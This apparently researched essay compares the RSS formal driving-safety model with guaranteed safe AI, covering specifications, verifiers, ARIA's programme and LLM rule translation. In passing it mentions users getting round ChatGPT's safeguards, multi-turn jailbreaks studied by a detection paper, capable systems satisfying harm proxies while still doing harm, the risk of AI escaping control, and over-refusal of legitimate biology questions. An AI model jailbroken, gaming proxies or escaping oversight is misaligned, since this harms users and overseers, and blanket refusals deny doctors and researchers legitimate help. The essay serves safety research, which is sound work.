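# Formal driving safety models as a precedent for specification-based safety of AI agents

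## What the driving model is and why AI safety researchers cite it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving. It uses distances, speeds and braking rates to define what a self-driving car must do to avoid ever causing a crash. Three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published the model in 2017 and proposed that industry and regulators adopt it. Guaranteed safe AI, a newer and much broader idea, is a family of proposals for giving AI systems a mathematical proof of safety or a dependable upper limit on risk. A group of researchers named and defined it in 2024.

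AI safety researchers cite RSS because it attempts for driving what guaranteed safe AI proposes for many activities. It must also account for people whose behaviour a car's designers can neither control nor fully predict, a difficulty that proofs about software can often avoid. An AI agent, meaning software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, faces the same difficulty whenever it sends a message, makes a purchase or deals with another agent.

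### Why RSS does not promise zero crashes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with an objection to demonstrating safety through road testing. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The paper assumes that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours of driving, or thirty billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

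Even a clean record of that length is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. The paper proves that the chance of seeing no accident is at least e⁻², or about 13 per cent; when p is very small, it is nearer 37 per cent. A car that misses the target can therefore easily produce the same record as one that never crashes. The researchers think simulation does not remove the problem, because a simulator may reproduce traffic faithfully around one version of the driving software and fail for the next, whose odd manoeuvres confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

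A proof of safety is therefore desirable, but the paper rules out early on proving that the car will never be in an accident. It calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. On a busy highway, a car in the middle lane may have other cars close in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves inwards, the car in the middle cannot escape, and no action available beforehand would have made a collision impossible. Forbidding the car to enter such a position would mean keeping it in the parking lot, because the position arises on every highway with more than two lanes.

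Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors promise instead that the car will never be part of the cause of an accident, and that it will be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. They took the idea from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where the duty of care obliges people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. The law does not define "reasonable" in metres or seconds, so courts work out its meaning case by case. Drivers rely on assumptions about the worst that others are likely to do, because anyone who guarded against everything physically possible could not drive. RSS turns one set of these assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors call the result an "interpretation" of the duty of care, which is apt because other interpretations are possible and a legislature or court might prefer one of them.

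The paper sets three goals for any interpretation of the law. One is soundness, meaning that the interpretation should match how people understand the law. As part of soundness, the paper adds that there should ideally be no accidents if every road user follows the model.

The interpretation should also be useful. The paper's example of a careful but useless one is that a car must never affect anyone else's driving. Such a car could change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody behind would need to slow down. In most cities it would wait a long time for that gap and block traffic.

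Finally, the interpretation should be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers can prove that a given car follows it. Many sensible-looking rules fail this requirement because of what the paper calls butterfly effects. A harmless action may lead, through a long chain of events, to an accident that is the car's own fault, and no one can check every chain. The rules are therefore designed so that a proof can proceed one step at a time.

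There is a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. For instance, the formula for a safe following distance depends on how hard the car in front might brake. A higher assumed value covers more real cases but makes driving more timid, which slows traffic. The paper leaves such values to be agreed with regulators.

The scope of RSS matters for any comparison with AI. The model covers driving decisions and assumes that hardware and software run without faults. The same paper treats sensing errors, such as a missed pedestrian, separately, using statistics. RSS does not depend on how the car makes its decisions, so the same rules can apply to hand-written code or a neural network.

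### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 definition comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They also start from the weakness of testing. Testers who try to provoke failures may miss the serious ones. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. The paper also gives a driving example. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that estimate holds only while people drive as they did during the test, and they may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

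The proposed alternative is a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure for establishing that the system meets the specification within the world model. At best, it produces a proof that covers every input. If that isn't feasible, it may produce an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power increases.

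The definition also says that the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

All of this makes the guarantee conditional, and the paper illustrates the effect with a small calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved the system safe within the model for n steps. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent, even if the proof is flawless.

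People are hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list the actions a person might take, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against every one. RSS treats other drivers the same way. The car in front may brake at any rate up to a fixed limit, and the proof has to hold for all of those rates.

The other parts of RSS find a place in the scheme as well.

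| Component | What it does in guaranteed safe AI | Counterpart in RSS |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what others may do | Equations of vehicle motion, plus assumed limits on how other road users behave |
| Safety specification | States which behaviours or effects are acceptable | The driving rules: keep a safe distance, and respond in a set way once it is lost |
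| Verifier | Proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification | A proof by induction that a car obeying the rules never causes a crash, plus checks at run time that the car does obey them |

The 2024 paper does not draw this correspondence itself. It works through a self-driving example, but uses a "rulebook", a set of driving rules with an order of priority, and a world model that it expects to be largely probabilistic. It also calls for monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold on the road, and for a backup system with its own smaller specification when those assumptions fail.

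The three-part scheme fits RSS loosely in two places. The first is how cautious the world model is. Dalrymple et al. ask for a model that overstates the possibilities where feasible, whereas RSS deliberately leaves some out. A car in front may be physically able to brake harder than the assumed limit, and if it does, the proof no longer applies. Anyone judging RSS by the 2024 definition would want to know how often this happens, which the proof doesn't show.

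The RSS specification also has two layers. The first is a set of rules of conduct that the car must obey and can check as it drives. The second is the outcome the public cares about, which is that the car causes no crashes. It takes a proof to show that obeying the rules produces that outcome. A specification for an AI agent will probably need both layers too, along with an argument that connects them.

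The two papers use "sound" differently. In the 2024 paper, an upper bound on risk is sound if the true probability never exceeds it, which is a mathematical property. In the RSS paper, soundness means agreement with human judgement, which no theorem can establish. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities to which more than a hundred conference participants contributed, uses a clearer pair of terms. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. In these terms, checking the soundness of RSS is validation.

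### Manheim's argument from self-driving cars

The comparison between the two fields draws heavily on David Manheim's September 2024 post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. Manheim offered self-driving cars as a counterexample to critics of provably safe AI who accept that proofs work for some software but doubt that they help once a system acts in the physical world and among people.

Manheim's design has three layers. The bottom layer is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, which engineers can prove free of certain faults such as buffer overflows and deadlocks. The second is the sensors. Engineers can't prove that a camera will see every pedestrian, but they can estimate failure rates and reduce them with redundant parts. The third is RSS, a formal definition of safe driving. If the code provably follows RSS whenever the sensors are right, and the sensors are wrong at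 a known low rate, then engineers can prove an upper bound on the risk that the car causes a crash. Manheim also suggests safeguards for the neural networks that do the driving, including simpler, proven code that restricts what they can do.

Manheim states that he is not arguing that guaranteed safe AI solves AI safety in general, or that it could. He also concedes that he would be adding proof to a problem that is already largely solved. The guarantee is conditional. Engineers would show that the car will not crash in a given situation if Newtonian physics is correct, but they would not prove the physics. His first list of conditions was too short, so he later edited the post to exclude pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors.

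Manheim's edits to his informal summary of RSS are instructive for anyone writing a specification. Much of what he added was assumptions about the world, but he also changed the promise itself. He had first written that such cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" and added a mention of a low but finite probability.

Manheim describes a design but reports no car built to it and no measured risk. The example is useful as evidence because RSS exists. Anyone who claims that nobody can give a checkable definition of safe conduct among human beings has to account for the one Mobileye wrote in 2017. The example does much less to answer doubts about the sensors or how the layers fit together.

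Manheim also considers risks outside driving. He notes that helping with a bioterror attack is illegal for a person, so a rule for AI systems could follow existing law, as RSS does, and have them refuse doubtful cases freely, without modelling the human body and every pathogen. He sees no such shortcut for the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because the rules would have to differ substantially from human law and people would first have to work out what counts as safe. This seems right, and it limits how far the precedent applies, since Mobileye had a body of law and a century of driving custom to interpret, and neither exists for much of what AI agents do.

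### Where the guaranteed-safety programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million programme on the idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public description, lists Nora Ammann as programme director. She took over from David Dalrymple. Both co-wrote the 2024 paper, on which Dalrymple is the first-named author.

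The programme has changed a good deal since it began in mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that releases an AI's output once it has passed verification. ARIA had set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for this.

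ARIA stopped that selection in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations. The abilities the money was meant to produce now seemed likely to arrive without it, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, the part of the programme closest to self-driving cars. ARIA said events had falsified the programme's working hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available.

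In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed the programme's new direction. The £18 million went to open-source software that AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs at scale. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme still plans to address physical systems later. One design in the thesis combines a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and certifies the behaviour of the whole system.

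ARIA's programme might have produced a second worked case in the physical world, but for now its proofs are about software. The comparison with RSS still partly holds, because attackers in software security play the role that other drivers play in RSS, and ARIA asks applicants to state their assumptions about attackers before they prove anything.

In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann explained why she expects proofs to become affordable. Verifying seL4, a microkernel of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. But on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, though only 27 per cent in another. The letter advertised a £20 million call for proposals, which closed on 1 July 2026.

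Another funding round followed in September. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, an application deadline of 31 October and a date of 30 November for notifying applicants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, as updated by November, describes a rolling call with quarterly reviews, in which a central red team attacks each verified system. The agency had yet to announce the winners of the earlier call.

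Even when proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to write the specification and choose the assumptions. Ammann concedes in her letter that a proof is only as strong as these, and that getting them right for a real system remains hard. Mobileye's researchers had to do this work by hand for driving, starting with what "reasonable care" means when one car follows another in a single lane.

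## Turning a norm of reasonable conduct into a rule that can be checked

A computer cannot check whether a driver is taking reasonable care, but it can check whether a gap is longer than 43 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues got from one to the other in two stages. They first restated the duty of care as five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not recklessly pull in front of another car.
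3. Treat right of way as something others give you, never as something you seize.
4. Be careful wherever you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

These rules are still too vague for a machine, because people can argue over "recklessly" and "careful" just as they argue over "reasonable". The second stage replaces such words with definitions based on position, speed and acceleration. It begins with the first rule, on a single-lane road where cars cannot move sideways.

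### From "do not hit someone from behind" to a distance in metres

The paper rejects the obvious definition, that a car that hits another from behind is responsible for the crash, because of a counterexample. Two cars are driving slowly up a hill when the front one rolls backwards into the one behind. Most people would blame the front car. The paper therefore assumes at first that cars never go backwards, and deals with the exceptions later.

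The rule then specifies how much room the rear car must leave so that it can always stop in time. The definition assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes suddenly, but no harder than a set maximum. The rear car takes some time to respond, and during that time it may accelerate, up to another set maximum. It then brakes at a set minimum rate or harder until it stops. The distance is safe if the cars do not collide under any of these conditions.

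Calculating that distance requires knowing when the two cars are closest. The model assumes that the front car may brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. After their speeds match, the front car is therefore slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest, so comparing their stopping distances is enough.

Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during it. The rear car's minimum braking is b, and the front car's maximum braking is B. The minimum safe distance is:

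d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², the rear car's minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the front car's maximum braking is 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it responds | 10.0 m |
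| ½aρ² | Extra distance if it accelerates as hard as allowed during that time | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Distance it then needs to stop, from a speed that has risen to 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| u²/(2B) | Distance the front car covers while stopping, which is subtracted | 25.0 m |
| d | Minimum safe distance | about 43 m |

The rear car needs about 68 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the rear car must start at least 43 metres behind. At 20 m/s, it covers that distance in a little over two seconds.

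Most of the distance comes from the difference in braking between the two cars. The half-second delay directly adds only about 10 metres, although acceleration during the delay also lengthens the stop that follows. Speed has a large effect because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the other values unchanged, the safe distance is about 16 metres when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and about 83 metres at 30 m/s. If the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 10 m/s, it is about 62 metres.

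A car can lose its safe distance simply because the driver ahead slows down, so the model also needs a rule for what the rear car does next. On the single-lane road, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a proper response. During the response time it may still accelerate, but by no more than the set maximum. After that, it must brake at the minimum rate or harder for as long as the danger lasts. If it has already stopped, it must stay where it is. A program can test each of these requirements against a log of speeds and distances.

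The model treats two cars moving towards each other as an exception, because neither is in front or behind. It requires both to brake, and can require harder braking from the car going against the direction of its lane. The same rule covers a parked car that suddenly reverses at speed towards the car behind it.

Even sideways movement had to be defined. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane moves further from the lane's centre, yet no one would say it is changing position in traffic. The model therefore defines sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, which also allows curved roads to be treated as if they were straight.

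### Why driving suited this method

The formula needs only three measurements, all of which a car can make: its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The other four numbers are constants that people can settle in advance. The formula doesn't depend on what either driver knows, wants or intends, which would be much harder to measure.

The researchers also started from a norm that courts had already refined through many collision cases. Agreement about simple cases was just as useful. The hill example refuted the first definition only because almost everyone agrees that the rear car is not to blame. People agree less about the constants, such as how hard a front car might brake.

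Someone writing a rule for an AI agent can first check whether each of these conditions holds. If the agent transfers money, the rule can refer to the amount, the recipient and the account balance, and plenty of law and business practice covers who may authorise a payment. If the agent gives personal advice, the rule's writer has much less to use, because the agent may not know who is asking and reasonable people often disagree about whether the advice was good.

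### Rulebooks and obligations

RSS is one way to write down driving norms. Dalrymple and colleagues chose another, a rulebook, for their own driving example. Each rule in a rulebook can take a different form, such as a logical condition, a limit on a probability or a score to be minimised. The rules are ordered by priority, though not every pair has to be ranked. For example, a rulebook might put avoiding pedestrians above staying in the lane, and staying in the lane above a smooth ride. A car that has to swerve around a child can then cross the line and still comply with the rulebook.

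RSS is designed to avoid most conflicts between duties. For instance, a car has no duty to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because that could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front. This makes checking easier, but it requires a set of compatible duties, and the instructions given to an AI agent are often incompatible. For example, "Answer the customer fully" and "do not reveal other customers' data" will eventually conflict, and ranking them at least makes the intended result explicit.

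The other approach starts from the difference between what a car will do and what it ought to do. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the car always keeps its distance" or "the car eventually stops". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, argue that temporal logic handles obligations badly. In the usual logic of necessity, anything necessary is also true. If "the car ought to change lanes" means that changing lanes is necessary, it follows that the car does change lanes. But drivers sometimes fail to meet their obligations. When that happens, the specification contradicts itself and can't be used to work out what the driver should do next.

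Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead use a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. It represents the future as a branching tree, and each action by the car closes off some branches. The car "sees to it" that something happens if it happens on every branch the action leaves open, whatever other drivers do. Each branch also has a value. One action is better than another if it leads to higher-valued branches regardless of what other drivers choose. The car ought to ensure an outcome if all of its best actions would ensure it.

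Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used this logic to formalise part of RSS, including an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. They then derived that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, which they considered undesirable. A defender of RSS could reply that the translation is at fault, because it required many small decisions about what the original rules meant. Either way, the rule would need clarifying, and they found the problem without a road test. They also wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a particular obligation, and tried it on a highway driving controller.

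Permissions are likely to matter even more for AI agents than for cars. A company may tell an agent that it can issue refunds, except on certain products, which need a manager's approval. A specification that only lists forbidden states does not fully capture this permission and its exceptions.

### How formal the specification can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing a safety specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

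| Level | Kind of specification | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An agent with no stated limits |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | Raters score an agent's replies |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A written conduct policy that a language model applies |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The safe distance in RSS |
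| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms | A ban on paying fraudulent invoices, with a trained classifier to detect fraud |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | AI-drafted access rules that people have reviewed |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at great effort | A full formal definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | None |

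RSS fits best at level 3. It took a lot of work, but it covers only whether a car's driving decisions cause a crash. It does not cover whether the car is going to the right place or whether its passenger is planning a robbery.

The rating also depends on treating perception as a separate problem. The formula takes the position of the car in front as given, but a neural network may have to find that car in a camera image. The working vehicle as a whole looks more like level 4. Engineers can accept this because they can test perception against the true positions of cars. An agent may have no equivalent test, because people may not agree on, for example, whether an email is manipulative.

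Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require reliably extracting beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases under either version.

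Designers often fall back on a proxy for harm, something that usually accompanies it and is easier to measure. A capable system may then find actions that satisfy the proxy and still do harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The following distance in RSS is also a proxy, but unlike a chatbot's list of blocked words, it has a proof connecting it to crashes. A car may follow as closely as the formula permits, and the proof still covers it as long as the assumptions hold.

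### How well language models translate rules

Writing formal rules by hand takes scarce expertise, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. It reports that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into formal rules on one benchmark had the right meaning, and warns that a proof based on a wrong translation gives false assurance.

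Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on translating descriptions of simple planning puzzles into PDDL, the standard language for planning software. In one kind of puzzle, a robot hand has to rearrange stacks of blocks. The researchers turned each answer into a graph and compared it with a correct version, so a model could phrase the same problem differently and still get credit.

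Without any worked examples, GPT-4o produced PDDL that software could read in 96.1 per cent of cases. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of the problems, but only 24.8 per cent matched the problems described in the text. The higher figure, 34.2 per cent, comes from a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task. Both models date from 2024, so the range does not show the spread of results today. Many of the errors were rather technical. The models kept adding type declarations that the puzzle's definition did not use, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

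Newer models do better on short requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83 per cent of its first attempts correct, compared with 63 per cent for the weakest model. The sample is small, and the researchers judged correctness by hand.

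One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 5 of 30 attempts formalised it correctly. A typical wrong answer stated that the override was permitted if neither condition applied, but did not forbid it when one of them did. Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could listen. Models often formalised one half and omitted the other, and 8 of 30 attempts succeeded. These requirements involve permissions and roles, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted a special logic for and which are common in instructions to agents.

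Driving law is hard to translate into formulas. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, compared 108 entries from Virginia's driving code with a standard benchmark. The benchmark's requirements averaged 9 words, and the legal texts 273. Four language-model generators produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7 per cent of the benchmark's requirements, but for only 25 per cent of the legal texts.

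Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguity in the language, which a better model would not remove. For example, an instruction to go first to one place and then to another could be read as forbidding an earlier visit to the second place, or as allowing it. The benchmarks' answer keys were based on the second reading, but Saha and colleagues think the word "first" suggests the other one. Across two datasets, they dropped 60 examples, or 31 per cent, because the two readings led to different formulas. An ambiguous sentence in a legal or safety specification cannot be dropped, so somebody has to decide what it means.

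Their own system exposes these differences by converting each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts or rejects sequences of events, and finding sequences that some candidates accept and others reject. A language model then checks these cases against the original text, and the generators revise their formulas. For 89 of the 106 laws that the researchers reviewed, the resulting formula met a necessary condition for correctness. A formula can meet that condition and still be wrong, so at most 84 per cent of the reviewed translations were correct.

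### Checking that a formal rule means what its author intended

Software can easily catch a rule with broken syntax, but it is much worse at catching a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translation reverses an inequality, and a solver correctly reports that both the original and the reversed version can be satisfied. The same could happen to the safe-distance rule, because "keep a gap of more than 43 metres" and "keep a gap of less than 43 metres" are both consistent instructions.

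Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested a more careful process. Their software checks whether a translated planning problem is readable, fits the domain and has a valid solution. A language model then compares it with the original description, and the system has up to two attempts to repair errors. Problems that passed every check could still differ substantially from the reference version. The same happened with the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, particularly on problems involving time and quantities. Not every difference from a reference is a mistake, but passing the checks did not guarantee that the translation matched the intended problem.

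Good results on tasks do not settle the question either. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system using GPT-5.4 translated planning problems and solved every one in three of four test sets. This suggests that translation is good enough for many puzzles, where success means that the final plan worked. But a safety rule with a missing exception may work for months before a case arises in which the exception matters.

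Developers are already applying this kind of translation to agents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that converts an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into code that restricts the agent's actions. A parser checks for contradictions, rules that have no effect and similar faults. A language model judges whether the code matches the meaning of the original text, so part of the reason for trusting the formal rule is still at level 2.

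Tools can help human reviewers check rules more accurately. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool for checking rules about who may use which resources in cloud computing systems. It works out which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39 to 93 per cent. Access rules are more orderly than most human norms, but the method is worth copying. Before reviewers approve a formal rule, they should see what it would allow and forbid, including cases where two plausible versions differ.

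### When the rule does not exist yet

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecGuard* that traffic law has written rules to translate into formal ones, but safe conversation does not. They wanted to detect jailbreaks (attempts to talk a language model out of its safety restrictions) that stretch over several messages. Researchers had sorted such attacks into categories, but the categories did not specify what a model must or must not do, and nobody had written those rules down, even informally.

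Li and colleagues built their own rules from security policies, known attacks and sample dialogues. They defined 15 basic facts about a conversation, such as whether the user has set out a harmful aim and whether the model has supplied detailed instructions. They combined these into ten forbidden patterns, four within a single exchange and six across neighbouring exchanges. A harmful request alone never counts as a violation, because the model must also have given substantial help.

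Much of the difficulty lay in choosing the basic facts. If one of them is "the reply is unsafe", the formal rule adds nothing to a judgement someone has already made. If the facts are particular words or phrases, an attacker can evade the rule by rephrasing the request. RSS avoided both problems by using distance and speed, which are neither verdicts nor superficial clues. Li and colleagues had to find something similar in language. Their facts are useful, but deciding whether a model has provided "substantial" help still takes more judgement than measuring speed. Courts and the public also haven't tested these ten patterns as they have tested the duty of care.

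For some dangers, the law may give designers more to start from. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim proposes basing a rule about bioweapons on criminal law. The prohibition already exists, and hardly anyone disputes the clear cases. A designer who borrows it doesn't have to settle what "harm" means in general.

But criminal law supplies the norm but not the measurable variables. Whether assistance is a crime often depends on what the helper knew or intended, and engineers have trouble establishing what an AI system knows or intends. The user's purpose is also hidden, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about a virus. Courts also hear far fewer bioterrorism cases than car crash cases, so there is much less precedent to show where lawful help ends.

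Manheim is willing to have AI systems refuse doubtful cases, which seems sensible for a danger on this scale. But a system that refuses every doubtful biology question has a drawback RSS researchers would recognise from a car that waits forever for a perfect gap. It would leave people such as doctors and vaccine researchers without answers.

A narrower rule may be easier to check at a different point in the process. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and Manheim mentions a guarantee that every synthesis order goes through screening. A machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list, and this check doesn't require knowing what the customer intends. Experts would still have to draw up the list, and the rule would not cover someone who obtains a pathogen another way.

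## Deciding what to assume about other agents

The safe-distance rule protects the rear car only because the model assumes a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. Any guarantee about an agent that shares its surroundings with others needs assumed limits on what those others will do, because otherwise one of them could always cause the bad outcome. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which a car in dense traffic assumes that every other driver is trying to hit it and should therefore expect a collision every few seconds. Assuming instead that everyone else follows the traffic rules perfectly makes a proof easier but leaves the car unprepared for a driver who runs a red light.

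A designer has to choose a reasonable worst case, which is the worst behaviour the agent must be prepared for and is less extreme than the worst that is physically possible. Some events are easy to exclude. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, excludes the possibility that a comet hits the car in front and stops it dead. Hardly anyone would blame the driver behind for failing to plan for that. Emergency braking is harder to settle, because it does happen and cars differ in how hard they can brake.

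### How one assumption changes the safe distance

In the earlier example, both cars travelled at 20 m/s and the front car could brake at up to 8 m/s². In the table below, only the front car's braking limit changes. The last column shows roughly how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were five metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
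|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | about 35 m | 1,800 |
| 8 m/s² | about 43 m | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | about 48 m | 1,350 |
| No limit | about 68 m | 980 |

With no limit on assumed braking, the front car could stop instantly, so the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic could not flow normally. In the example, the lane would carry about a third less traffic than with a limit of 8 m/s².

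The table quantifies the trade-off between soundness and usefulness. To allow for harder braking by the car in front, the rear car must always leave a longer gap, which takes up road space. Measuring more carefully doesn't avoid this trade-off, because the rear car can't know what brakes the car in front has.

Too much caution can reduce safety. Early methods for dealing with hidden traffic assumed the worst case, such as an infinitely long vehicle coming out from behind an obstruction at top speed. According to *Don't double it* (2026), such assumptions can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and create danger by making the self-driving car unpredictable to others.

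RSS adds assumptions about what a car cannot see. If a building hides the main road, there could always be a car behind it going fast enough to make pulling out unsafe. RSS lets a car waiting to pull out assume that hidden cars stay below some reasonable speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority.

RSS also lets a car assume that the car it is following is keeping its own safe distance. Without this assumption, a follower travelling at 30 m/s and able to brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of about 45 metres, in case the leader was hiding a stationary car. Highway drivers often keep much less. With the assumption, the follower may hit the stationary car if the leader swerves around it at the last moment.

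The assumptions about pedestrians depend on the street. In one RSS example, a person standing in a residential road takes half a second to respond, and speeds up and slows down at no more than 2 m/s². That person could cover about 50 centimetres before stopping, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. The 2 m/s² limit is well below what a human body can do, since Usain Bolt's estimated acceleration is about 3 m/s². On a faster road with a pavement, a car may assume that people on the pavement won't suddenly run into the traffic.

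### Who sets the values

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because they determine what a driver is entitled to expect of others. They would allow different values for human and robotic drivers, and for wet or icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that the balance between safety and usefulness depends on local culture, so the values should suit where the car drives.

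As a first step, the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the assumptions about other road users that designers of a safety model must consider. The standard is still active, and a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user.

For each common driving situation, the standard identifies which movements by other road users could bring them closer to the self-driving car, and requires an assumed limit on each movement. When the car is following another vehicle, the only required limit is on how hard that vehicle brakes. When the two are side by side, the standard requires limits on sideways speed and acceleration, among others. It gives the form of these limits but leaves the numbers to be filled in.

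The limits must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This can include breaking the law, and in one of the situations a pedestrian may be crossing against the signal. *WG*, the IEEE working group's page, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also describes a 2024 companion document on choosing and validating the numbers.

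When IEEE was completing the standard in January 2022, its working group could point to only two regulatory precedents for those numbers. German rules allowed a self-driving car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automatic lane-keeping classed braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

Traffic data can help set these assumptions, but it can also mislead. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) estimated some of the values the standard leaves open, using almost three hours of drone footage from a German university campus. It took the largest observed value as the limit. Across 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2 m/s², a fifth of the German figure.

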